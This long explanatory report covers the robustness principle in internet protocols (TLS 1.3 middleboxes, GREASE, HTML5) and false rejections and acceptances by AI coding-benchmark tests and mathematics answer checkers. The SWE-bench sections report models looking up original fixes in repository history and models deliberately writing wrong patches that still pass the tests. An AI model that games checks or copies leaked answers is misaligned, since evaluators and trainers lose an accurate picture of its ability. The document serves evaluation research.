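The principle never meant accepting all input. At the 1980 bake-off, a program scored nothing if it skipped the checksum, a number calculated from the message that helps reveal damage in transit. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 1989) repeated the principle in its requirements for internet software and told programmers in the same passage to assume that the network was full of malicious senders.

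### Leaving room for new features

Tolerance also lets engineers change a protocol without replacing every program at once. *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (Allman, 2011) gives the example of a message with a spare field that senders must set to zero. Old programs send zero but don't check the field when they receive a message. If a later version uses the field for a new feature, the old programs ignore it and keep working. If they had checked for zero, they would have rejected every message that used the feature.

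The IETF gave similar advice about lists. If a specification defines four error codes, a program must not break when a fifth appears. Deequ's list of five countries fails in this way when a sixth appears.

Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail, also points out that a faulty program might leave random data in the spare field. Nobody would notice, because no receiver checks it. Years later, programs that support a new feature that uses the field would read the random data as an instruction. If the faulty program is popular, the designers may be unable to use the field.

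### How an error becomes part of the protocol

Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against the robustness principle in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), written for the Internet Architecture Board. They agree that programs should survive bugs and attacks, but they object to accepting messages that the specification doesn't provide for.

The argument against accepting irregular input starts with a program that sends a slightly wrong message. Other programs accept it, so its developer never learns of the mistake, and the program spreads. New programs must then accept the same mistake, or they won't work with the old one. The mistake becomes part of the protocol in practice, even though it isn't in the specification. Engineers call programs that copy such mistakes "bug-for-bug compatible".

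Faulty rejections can also become permanent. Some servers closed the connection if a browser's opening message ended with an empty item, although the specification allowed items in any order. These servers were so common that browser makers had to put a non-empty item last.

Thomson and Schinazi think a protocol tends to settle into one of two states. If most programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its developer has to fix it. If most are tolerant, faulty programs survive and every new program has to tolerate their faults. Thomson and Schinazi prefer strictness, with clear error messages and regular corrections to the specification. This requires enough strict programs that a new program is likely to interact with one. A single strict program among tolerant ones mostly inconveniences its own users, who see it fail where its competitors work.

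Thomson and Schinazi's argument is strongest when the person who receives the error can fix its cause. A developer can correct a program once for all its users, but someone whose valid email address is rejected can't correct the website's pattern. Thomson and Schinazi accept that flexibility can help when ordinary people write the input, and that their advice doesn't suit software that nobody can update. The board did not approve the document unanimously, because some engineers doubted that its advice applied as widely as it suggested.

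### One message, two readings

Tolerance can also create a security flaw when two programs handle the same message. Suppose a payment message should contain one amount, but somebody sends one that contains 10 and then 1,000. The specification doesn't cover this. A checking program reads the first amount and approves the payment because it is under the limit of 100. The program that makes the payment reads the last amount and pays 1,000.

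Either reading would be reasonable on its own. The flaw arises because the two programs read the message differently, and it would disappear if either program rejected the message.

The IP specification allowed a similar disagreement. Networks can split a message into fragments, and two fragments sometimes contain different data for the same position. The specification's sample procedure keeps whichever copy arrived later, but programmers don't have to follow it and could keep the earlier one. A security device and the computer it protects might then assemble different messages from the same fragments.

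In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (2012), Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus argue that misinterpretations of the principle helped make the internet insecure. Allman would tolerate less irregular input where the risk is higher. He sees little harm in a mail program accepting lines longer than the official limit of 998 characters. But he thinks a program that reads a digital certificate, which helps prove a website's identity, should probably reject one containing an illegal character, because the character could be part of an attack.

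### Servers that hung up on an unfamiliar version

Some of the worst false rejections on the internet came from programs that were too strict about TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. Sullivan's December 2017 article *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* explains how the problem began.

A browser opens a connection by sending the number of the newest TLS version it supports. The server should reply with the newest version that both support. TLS 1.2 has the number 3.3, for historical reasons, and TLS 1.3 was going to have 3.4. An older server that received 3.4 should have replied with 3.3. But when engineers scanned the internet, many of their measurements showed over 3% of servers disconnecting instead. This fault had no visible effect until browsers began to offer 3.4, so the servers' developers had no reason to look for it.

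Faulty servers had also rejected valid connections from browsers that offered TLS 1.2. Browser makers kept these servers working by retrying failed connections with successively older versions. However, an attacker on the network could fake the failures and push a browser back to SSL 3.0, a protocol from the 1990s. In October 2014 researchers published a serious weakness in SSL 3.0, and the retries exposed much of the web to it. The servers' false rejections had led browsers to accept connections that were much less secure than both sides could support.

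Firefox and Chrome had removed the retries by 2016, and their makers didn't want to restore them. Instead, the designers of TLS 1.3 had browsers send the old version number, 3.3, and list the versions they really supported in an extension, an optional part of the message that older servers ignore. This worked with most servers.

### Network devices that rejected TLS 1.3

The next obstacle was middleboxes, devices that companies and mobile networks install between the browser and the server to inspect traffic, and that may block it. In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some users. For some of these users, it failed on every website, although TLS 1.2 still worked.

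TLS 1.3 dropped several fields that no longer did anything. Some devices treated these fields as essential because every earlier version had included them. Sullivan explains that the developers of such devices often test them on the traffic they see, without fully understanding every protocol. Their rules had overfitted to traffic from the earlier versions.

These are the failure rates from Sullivan's article and from Firefox's later experiment:

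| Test in 2017 | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3, original form | TLS 1.3, changed to resemble 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox connecting to Cloudflare | 2.2% | 3.9% | – |
| Chrome connecting to Gmail | 1.7% | 7.7% | – |
| Later Chrome experiment | 1.4% | – | 1.2% |
| Later Firefox experiment | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Some connections fail for unrelated reasons, such as a weak signal, so the share blocked because of TLS 1.3 is roughly the TLS 1.3 failure rate minus the TLS 1.2 failure rate. Rescorla (2017), in *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, put this difference at about 3.4 percentage points for Chrome, 1.5 for Firefox and close to zero for Facebook. The companies had tested different groups of users in different ways.

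The later Firefox experiment is the easiest to interpret, because every browser tried every TLS version tested. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) reports results from 160,809 copies of Firefox. Each copy tried to reach Gmail five times with each version, and a version counted as failed only if all five attempts failed. TLS 1.2 failed for 2,549 copies and the original TLS 1.3 for 4,743, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points. All were test copies of Firefox set to American English, so the rate may have been different elsewhere.

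Among 100 million users, an extra failure rate of 1.4% would leave 1.4 million people unable to reach a website after a browser update, and many would blame the browser.

### Making the new protocol look old

The designers of TLS 1.3 put the useless fields back so that the opening exchange looked like a browser resuming an earlier connection, with a made-up value in place of the old session's identifier. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, described the change in May 2018. Even older versions of TLS don't send the website's certificate in readable form when resuming a connection, so the devices accepted the exchange without it.

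In the Firefox experiment, this version failed for only 66 more browsers than TLS 1.2 did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chrome and Firefox then turned on TLS 1.3 for all users. Its share of connections to Cloudflare's websites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6% in May 2018.

The repair changed the valid input so that the devices' existing rules would accept it. Immigration lawyers did much the same when they wrote "N/A" in every empty box. The change did not weaken the encryption, but every TLS 1.3 connection now carries fields that are there only to get past faulty equipment.

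A company may have a good reason to block traffic that its devices can't inspect, but Sullivan thinks the assumptions behind these failures were often unintended. Even for a device owner who did want to block such traffic, a rule works badly if a few meaningless fields are enough to satisfy it.

Some products still failed after the repair. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, reports that the repaired version of TLS 1.3 broke the web pages used to control some Canon printers. The printers' software already used the number 40 for an experimental extension, and TLS 1.3 used 40 for something else. A Cisco device had nearly the opposite fault from the stricter products. It passed on the browser's offer of TLS 1.3 but couldn't handle the resulting connection.

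Faulty devices also delayed a security improvement. TLS 1.3 servers can put a signal in a random number to warn a browser that somebody has forced the connection down to an older version. Some devices copied this number from the server instead of generating their own, which made legitimate connections look like attacks. Benjamin (2018) announced in *TLS 1.3 updates from Chrome* that Chrome would temporarily stop checking for the signal, although another protection against the same attack remained. Chrome's engineers had told Cisco about the fault in December 2017, and Cisco released a fix in August 2018.

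### GREASE

The faulty servers and devices went unnoticed for years because nobody sent them anything unfamiliar. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, describes a way to find such faults early. The name comes from a comparison by Adam Langley, another engineer, between an unused part of a protocol and a joint that rusts shut. GREASE works like this:

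1. The designers reserve values that will never mean anything. For example, they set aside 16 extension numbers.
2. A browser picks some of these at random and adds them to the real values in its opening message.
3. A correct server ignores them, as it must ignore any value it doesn't know, and chooses from the others.
4. A faulty server rejects the message, so the connection fails. Its developer can discover this by testing the server with an ordinary browser, before many people have installed it.
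5. The browser should not try again without the extra values, because a successful retry would hide the fault.

Choosing the values at random discourages developers from writing an exception for any one of them. But if a browser changed the values on every connection, a faulty server might fail only occasionally, and an automatic retry might hide the failure. Benjamin therefore suggests keeping the same values for a period such as one browser release.

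At Georgia Tech, the pipeline's acceptance of malformed records came to light only when someone sent them deliberately. GREASE tests for false rejections in a similar way, by sending valid but unfamiliar messages. Because it runs continuously, it can also catch faults that developers introduce years after the first tests.

GREASE finds only faults that its own values trigger. The Canon printers could have ignored all 16 reserved extension numbers and still failed on number 40. Sullivan also points out that GREASE was designed to keep servers flexible, not the devices between clients and servers. It depends on popular programs using it, because a server's developer may never test with an obscure browser.

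### XHTML and HTML5

Web pages allow a large-scale comparison of strictness and tolerance. Authors write them in HTML, which uses tags to mark parts of a text. For example, the tags in `<b>one</b>` make "one" bold. Early browsers accepted almost any mistake, and Allman notes that leaving out closing tags became so common that it was a standard in practice. But browsers interpreted mistakes differently, so the same faulty page could look different in each.

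In 2000 the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes web standards, released XHTML, a version of HTML based on the strict rules of a format called XML. A program reading XML must stop normal processing at the first violation of XML's basic syntax. If a blog published its pages as XML and failed to convert a bare "&" in a reader's comment, visitors could see an error message instead of the article, even though they hadn't caused the error and couldn't fix it.

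Browsers seldom enforced the strict rule. Most websites that adopted XHTML labelled their pages as ordinary HTML, so browsers applied their usual tolerant rules. Internet Explorer, the most popular browser at the time, couldn't display correctly labelled XHTML pages until 2011.

HTML5 took another approach. Its authors, many of whom worked for browser makers, studied what browsers did with faulty pages and wrote a procedure that produces a defined result for any input. Take the line `<b>one <i>two</b> three</i>`, where the bold and italic tags overlap incorrectly:

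| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| XHTML | The browser stops and reports an error |
| HTML before HTML5 | Each browser makes its own guess |
| HTML5 | "one" is bold, "two" is bold and italic, "three" is italic |

The line is still an error in HTML5, and a tool for checking pages will report it to the author, but readers see the page anyway. Under XHTML, such a mistake kept readers from seeing the page, even though only the author could correct it.

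Accepting irregular input in web pages requires a long and complicated specification, which every browser maker has to follow exactly. Anyone who writes a filter to remove dangerous code from readers' comments also has to follow it exactly, because the filter and the browser must interpret each comment the same way.

### Tolerance with written rules

Thomson and Schinazi oppose undocumented tolerance, where each programmer decides what to do with a faulty message. They distinguish it from specified tolerance, where the specification defines the response and every program does the same.

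One example is BGP, the protocol that networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. The specification originally required a router to end its session with a neighbour that sent an invalid update. This could cut off many good routes because of one bad one, and the neighbour might only have passed on an error from elsewhere. Many routers didn't follow this rule, and some discarded only the affected route. In 2015 a new specification documented this milder practice and set out exactly what a router must do for each kind of error.

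Written rules would also solve the problem of the payment message with two amounts. If the specification required every program to use the first amount, the checking program and the paying program would agree, and nobody could use the difference to get around the limit. But the sender might have meant the second amount. A wrong guess about a payment can cost somebody money, which is more serious than a wrong guess about where italics end, so the better rule for payments is to reject the message and tell the sender why.

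## Software tests that fail correct AI-written code

An AI model taking a coding benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, usually gets one attempt and never sees the tests that judge it, so it can't respond to an error message and try again as a programmer can. In SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, the tests come from programmers who wrote them to check their own fix for a bug, and the benchmark uses them to judge every other fix for that bug.

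### Tests written for one repair

Open-source projects publish their code, often on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug describes it in a post called an issue. Somebody then writes a set of code changes called a patch, and usually adds tests that show it works. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the patch into the official code.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes SWE-bench as the most popular benchmark for automatic bug fixing. It consists of 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 projects in the programming language Python. Each task works like this:

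1. The benchmark restores the code to its state before the fix.
2. The model receives the code and the text of the issue, but not the tests or the original fix.
3. The model edits the code.
4. A program runs two sets of tests. The tests in one set failed before the original fix and passed after it. Those in the other set passed both times, so they show whether the new patch has broken something else.
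5. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

The maintainers' tests were adequate for confirming that their own fix worked. They knew what that fix looked like, so they had no reason to allow for solutions written by other people.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with exact wording, including two future version numbers. They settled on this wording in a discussion that isn't available to the model. The test would reject code that made the setting work or retired it with a different warning.

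### What three reviewers per task missed

In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 developers to help remove SWE-bench tasks whose tests could fail correct code. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI discarded a task if any of its raters found a serious flaw. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers had flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail valid solutions, and many for vague descriptions. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and called the new set SWE-bench Verified.

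The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the old set to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks were nearly impossible.

The problem turned out to be only partly solved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had run its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they found. They judged 59.4% of these tasks to have material flaws:

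- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for features that the task description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes programmers add about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue doesn't mention. A model could make the diagrams show every type hint correctly and still fail, because the tests would stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

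The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function for solving equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p) missed the solution x = 0 when a was divisible by p. The maintainers fixed this and two other problems in the function, and wrote tests for all three. The benchmark's task describes only the missing solution, so models often fixed that correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

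The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests cause some failures, so flawed tasks were bound to be overrepresented. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. It is probably higher, because a test that accepts o3's usual solution may still reject a different correct one. Both percentages count tasks, so they don't measure how many correct solutions the tests reject. The Pylint test rejects nearly every correct patch by someone who hasn't seen the original, while another flawed test might reject only a few.

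Some evidence suggests that false rejections were less common outside OpenAI's sample. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed project maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers would have merged a patch for only one of them (3.7%). With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%. Maintainers can also reject a correct patch because it is badly written, so METR's figure probably understates how often the tests failed working code.

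A flawed task survived the 2024 review only if all three reviewers overlooked the flaw or considered it minor. The reviewers may not have known the project, and they had to imagine correct solutions that the tests might reject, whereas by 2026 OpenAI had real failed attempts to learn from.

### Models that had seen the original fix

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, even though everyone should fail a test that demands an unmentioned detail. It probably succeeded because the projects are public and AI developers had trained their models on the fixes and release notes.

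One such task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests require a new option, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this option in about version 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. An equally skilled programmer who had never read Django's release notes would probably have failed the tests.

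OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the complete fix, with line numbers. These are the most striking examples, and they don't show how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered.

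A narrow test therefore misleads anyone comparing models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that a restrictive test can reward a patch for resembling a solution the model was never supposed to see. The test then fails an original solution and passes a remembered one, so scores can rise without any improvement in programming. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

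### The recommended replacement

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, people verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, conducted later in 2026, of this benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%). Unlike the 59.4%, both percentages describe the whole benchmark, although they leave out any broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI estimated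 that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

"Broken" here covers both false rejections, caused by overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions, and false acceptances, caused by low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The agents may have missed more low-coverage tests because these produce only passes, whereas unfair tests produce puzzling failures to investigate.

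Another audit counted individual patches instead of tasks. In May 2026 the startup Datacurve released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and compared the two. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

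| Benchmark | Correct patches that the tests rejected | Wrong patches that the tests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 24% of trials | 8.5% of trials |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% of trials | 0.3% of trials |

The two figures in the first row must be shares of all trials, because they add up to roughly the 32% of trials that Datacurve considered misjudged. VentureBeat instead presents them as the shares of correct patches rejected and wrong patches accepted. The tests must therefore have rejected more than 24% of the correct patches. If half of the patches were correct, for example, the tests rejected 48% of the correct ones and accepted 17% of the wrong ones.

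Datacurve had a commercial reason to criticise SWE-bench Pro, and it relied on a model's verdicts. Still, one of its examples shows the same fault that OpenAI found in Pylint's tests. The original fix had reorganised a private helper function. A model solved the task by writing the same logic directly where the program used it, and the tests failed because they tried to import code that existed only in the original fix.

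Datacurve also found that models could look up the answer, because the files supplied with each SWE-bench Pro task included the project's full history, with the original fix in it. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the fix in more than 12% of their reviewed attempts, which accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and about 18% of Opus 4.7's. The copied code may have worked, but these passes aren't evidence that the models could write it themselves.

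### Wrong patches that pass

To measure how easily a wrong patch could pass, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Sonnet 4 got a patch past the tests on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects, which the first version of the paper reported as a rate of 28.6%. Rajan later compared the patches with the original fixes and found that on three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch fixed the bug correctly, despite the instructions. Excluding those three tasks lowers the rate to 22.4%.

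The comparison runs the original fix and the new patch on the same 6 to 12 inputs and looks for different results. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more ways through:

| Model asked to write wrong patches | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affected a case described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
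| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing any of the original fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The middle column shares a weakness with the narrow tests because it is based on comparison with the original fix. Rajan acknowledges that a patch that behaves differently may be a valid alternative. The last column measures false acceptance better because it counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

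These rates describe what the tests would let through if a model tried to fool them. Wrong patches also pass when nobody has asked for them. Developers use software tests to choose which of a model's attempts to train it on, as they do with automatic checkers for mathematical answers. Rajan examined 873 patches from one such training set that had passed their tests, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the original fix on a case described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these 169 and judged 60 to be wrong (about 7% of all the patches), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The number of wrong patches depends on the AI reviewer, and a second model put it at 88.

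### The cost of stricter tests

New tests added to make up for lax ones can reject correct work. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the original, correct fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and some checked for the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

Running each new test on the original fix catches mistakes like these, but it doesn't catch a test that accepts only the original fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that adds tests to SWE-bench Verified. Some exercise code that the old tests never ran, and others target plausible but wrong patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that the researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the original fix. After they revised or removed those tests,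 the stricter benchmark rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about a fifth. A manual review covered 100 of the rejected patches, so the number of false rejections among the rest is uncertain.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) scores test suites on whether they accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, using 82,579 patches from AI models on 619 tasks. According to Rajan, only 9.21% of the test suites that language models wrote could do both. But SWEPatchTest counts a patch as correct if it passes the task's official tests, and 342 of the tasks come from SWE-bench Pro. If Pro's tests failed a correct patch, a new test suite that accepted it would get a lower score.

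The most thorough repair so far is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Over 404 hours, 23 engineers reviewed the flaws that an automated audit had flagged. They checked each repair by solving the task again without relying on the original solution. According to Rajan, they repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, far more than OpenAI had called broken.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, so the tests can have wrongly rejected its work on at most about four. Wrongly accepted code has been harder to eliminate. In a sample of 100 repaired tasks, Rajan got wrong patches past the tests on 23. Some of Opus 5's passes could therefore be undeserved, although Rajan's attacker was trying to produce wrong patches, unlike an ordinary user's model.

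### Checking behaviour instead of code

For DeepSWE, Datacurve wrote new tasks and new tests instead of collecting old ones. Epoch AI describes the tests as checking observable behaviour, not a specific implementation. For the Pylint task, such a test would run the diagram tool and check the output for the type hint, whatever the model had named its functions.

Researchers disagree about how well this prevents false acceptance. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined. The audits used different models and attempts. Rajan's 0.9% is a minimum, because a patch counted as wrong only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed that this was a fault.

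Tests can also fail correct code when its behaviour varies between runs. *RoboBugBench* (2026) tests each repair to robot software by running the robot three times in simulation, and the repair must succeed every time. If a correct repair works in 90% of runs, its chance of passing is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the test would reject more than a quarter of such repairs.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

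A patch can behave correctly and still be unwelcome, for instance because it is hard to read or changes files unnecessarily. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a project would accept the patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch fails if it misses any criterion the maintainer would insist on.

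FrontierCode has two protections against false rejection. On complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names and structure of the submitted code, so a function called something other than `get_annotation` need not cause a failure. Snorkel AI uses a similar method in *Senior SWE-Bench*, where an agent writes tests to suit each solution. FrontierCode also requires each task's author to write a second valid solution that differs from the first. If the second solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. To check for false acceptances, the author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution.

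Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misjudged attempts on their benchmark, FrontierCode, than on SWE-bench Pro. They measured this themselves, and they keep the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

One FrontierCode task shows how far the standard has moved from behaviour. The task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but the patch fails. The maintainer objects that if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line will move and the others won't.

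This is a false rejection if a valid patch only has to work today, but not if it must also be safe to change later. The objection at least concerns code quality, whereas Pylint users wouldn't care whether a function was called `get_annotation`. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria for merging. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one.

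Maintainers' judgement is also inconsistent. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although their own projects had already merged all of them. METR used this result to adjust for how strict the reviewers were. Even after the adjustment, they would have merged only roughly half of the patches from 2024 and 2025 models that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

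## Answer checkers that mark correct mathematics wrong

Programs that check mathematical answers often reject correct ones because of how a model wrote them, sometimes over a full stop at the end. This happens even though checking a mathematical answer should be easier than checking code. Nobody disputes that 1/2 equals 0.5, whereas two maintainers can reasonably disagree about whether a patch belongs in their project.

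An answer checker first extracts the final answer from a model's text, often by looking for a box that the model was required to put around it. It then normalizes the answer, for example by deleting spaces or converting several ways of typing a fraction into one. Finally, it compares the result with a reference answer and returns true or false. Hand-written code makes this comparison in a rule-based checker, and a language model makes it in a model-based checker.

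Researchers use these checkers to score models on benchmarks and to train them. During training, a model attempts a problem several times, the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the training program makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A false rejection on a benchmark only lowers the model's score, but during training it can teach the model to avoid a correct answer.

### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

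Xin's audit rewrites correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection of a rewritten answer is a proven error by the checker. For example, `\frac{1}{2}` is one half in LaTeX, a notation for typing formulas. Its value stays the same if you add a full stop or a line break, or replace `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which prints the fraction larger.

Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers. Of these, 2,990 came from well-known mathematics datasets, and Xin generated the other 2,000 to cover forms, such as sets, that are rare in those datasets. Some rewrites made the answer wrong, so that Xin could test whether a checker would accept it. Xin ran everything through four checkers, which produced 307,420 verdicts.

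Two of the checkers are settings of Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face. Its default setting reads LaTeX, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third checker, from the DeepSeek-Math project, tidies the two answer strings and compares them. The fourth is a cascade that compares the strings, then their numerical values, then their algebra.

| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted, in forms it claims to handle | Correct rewrites accepted, all 31,266 |
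|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The first column counts only the forms that each checker is supposed to handle, which Xin lists in a "contract matrix". The string comparison isn't supposed to handle sets or unreduced fractions, so its rejection of all 2,696 such rewrites doesn't count against it. That is fair to the developer, but anyone who trains a model with this checker still loses those answers. Xin describes the first column as results on identical inputs, although the matrix gives some checkers fewer inputs than others. The second column, calculated from Xin's counts, uses the same inputs for all four checkers, and the string comparison no longer ranks first.

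The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Nearly half of these disagreements involved forms that the plain setting isn't meant to handle. Based on Xin's counts, the settings disagreed on about 36% of the rewrites in forms that both are meant to handle.

A model's benchmark score therefore depends partly on a setting that researchers rarely report. Xin scored boxed answers separately, and their acceptance ranged from 0% to 75.1%. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

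### Full stops, crashes and large numbers

Xin found that whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejections by Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one standard checker accepted only about 94% of reference answers when comparing them with themselves, and had blamed the difficulty of reading LaTeX. Xin's result suggests that removing stray spaces and final full stops before comparing answers would be a much easier fix.

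However, the 93.0% partly reflects the choice of tests, because half of the correct rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of those and a similar 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but sets caused few of the failures because there were only 634 of them. Xin didn't measure how often real models write each form, so the mix of errors could be different for a model that answers many questions about sets.

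A checker can also fail by crashing or running out of time. Xin measures this with coverage, the share of inputs on which the checker returns any verdict. The cascade's coverage was 87.3%, and it accepted every correct rewrite it judged. The string comparison always returned a verdict and failed only by rejecting correct rewrites. The two fail on nearly the same inputs, although Xin concludes that they fail for opposite reasons. They agreed on 99.6% of the rewrites that both judged, so the cascade must have returned no verdict on almost everything the string comparison rejected.

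Separating crashes from rejections still helps with repairs, since a developer can send an answer that caused a crash to a second checker. It also prevents misleading scores. If an auditor counted crashes as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to catch every error. Salas's evaluation of planning puzzles had a similar problem because a missing software library made the checker appear to reject plans.

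The cascade also made a false acceptance that depends on the size of the number. It accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 1/10,000

If the reference is 5,000 and the model answers 5,001, the left side is 1/5,000, or 0.0002, and the cascade correctly rejects the answer. If the reference is 10,000 and the model answers 10,001, the left side is exactly 0.0001 and the cascade accepts the answer. For a reference of 250,000, the cascade accepts any answer within 25 of it.

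In Xin's tests, the cascade rejected all 1,081 answers that were off by one from a reference below 10,000, and accepted all 206 that were off by one from a larger reference. The overall false acceptance rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold, and would be higher if more of the references were large. A tolerance is sensible for rounded decimals, but if a question asks how many ways guests can be seated, 10,001 is wrong when the answer is 10,000. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

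### Correct answers that models really gave

Rewrites can show that a checker makes errors, but not how often models trigger them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on model-written answers. GPT-4o labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

Huang and colleagues report recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, which this report calls specificity. On four mathematics datasets, it ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. On WebInstruct-Verified, a more varied dataset that includes physics and finance, the three checkers scored 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, so even the best rejected 42% of the correct answers. All three almost never accepted a wrong answer.

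In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer to a trigonometry question is π/4, and a checker rejected a model's answer of 45°, which is the same angle in different units. A programmer could add a rule for degrees, but the next dataset might have answers in hours and minutes. The checkers also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules often misjudge.

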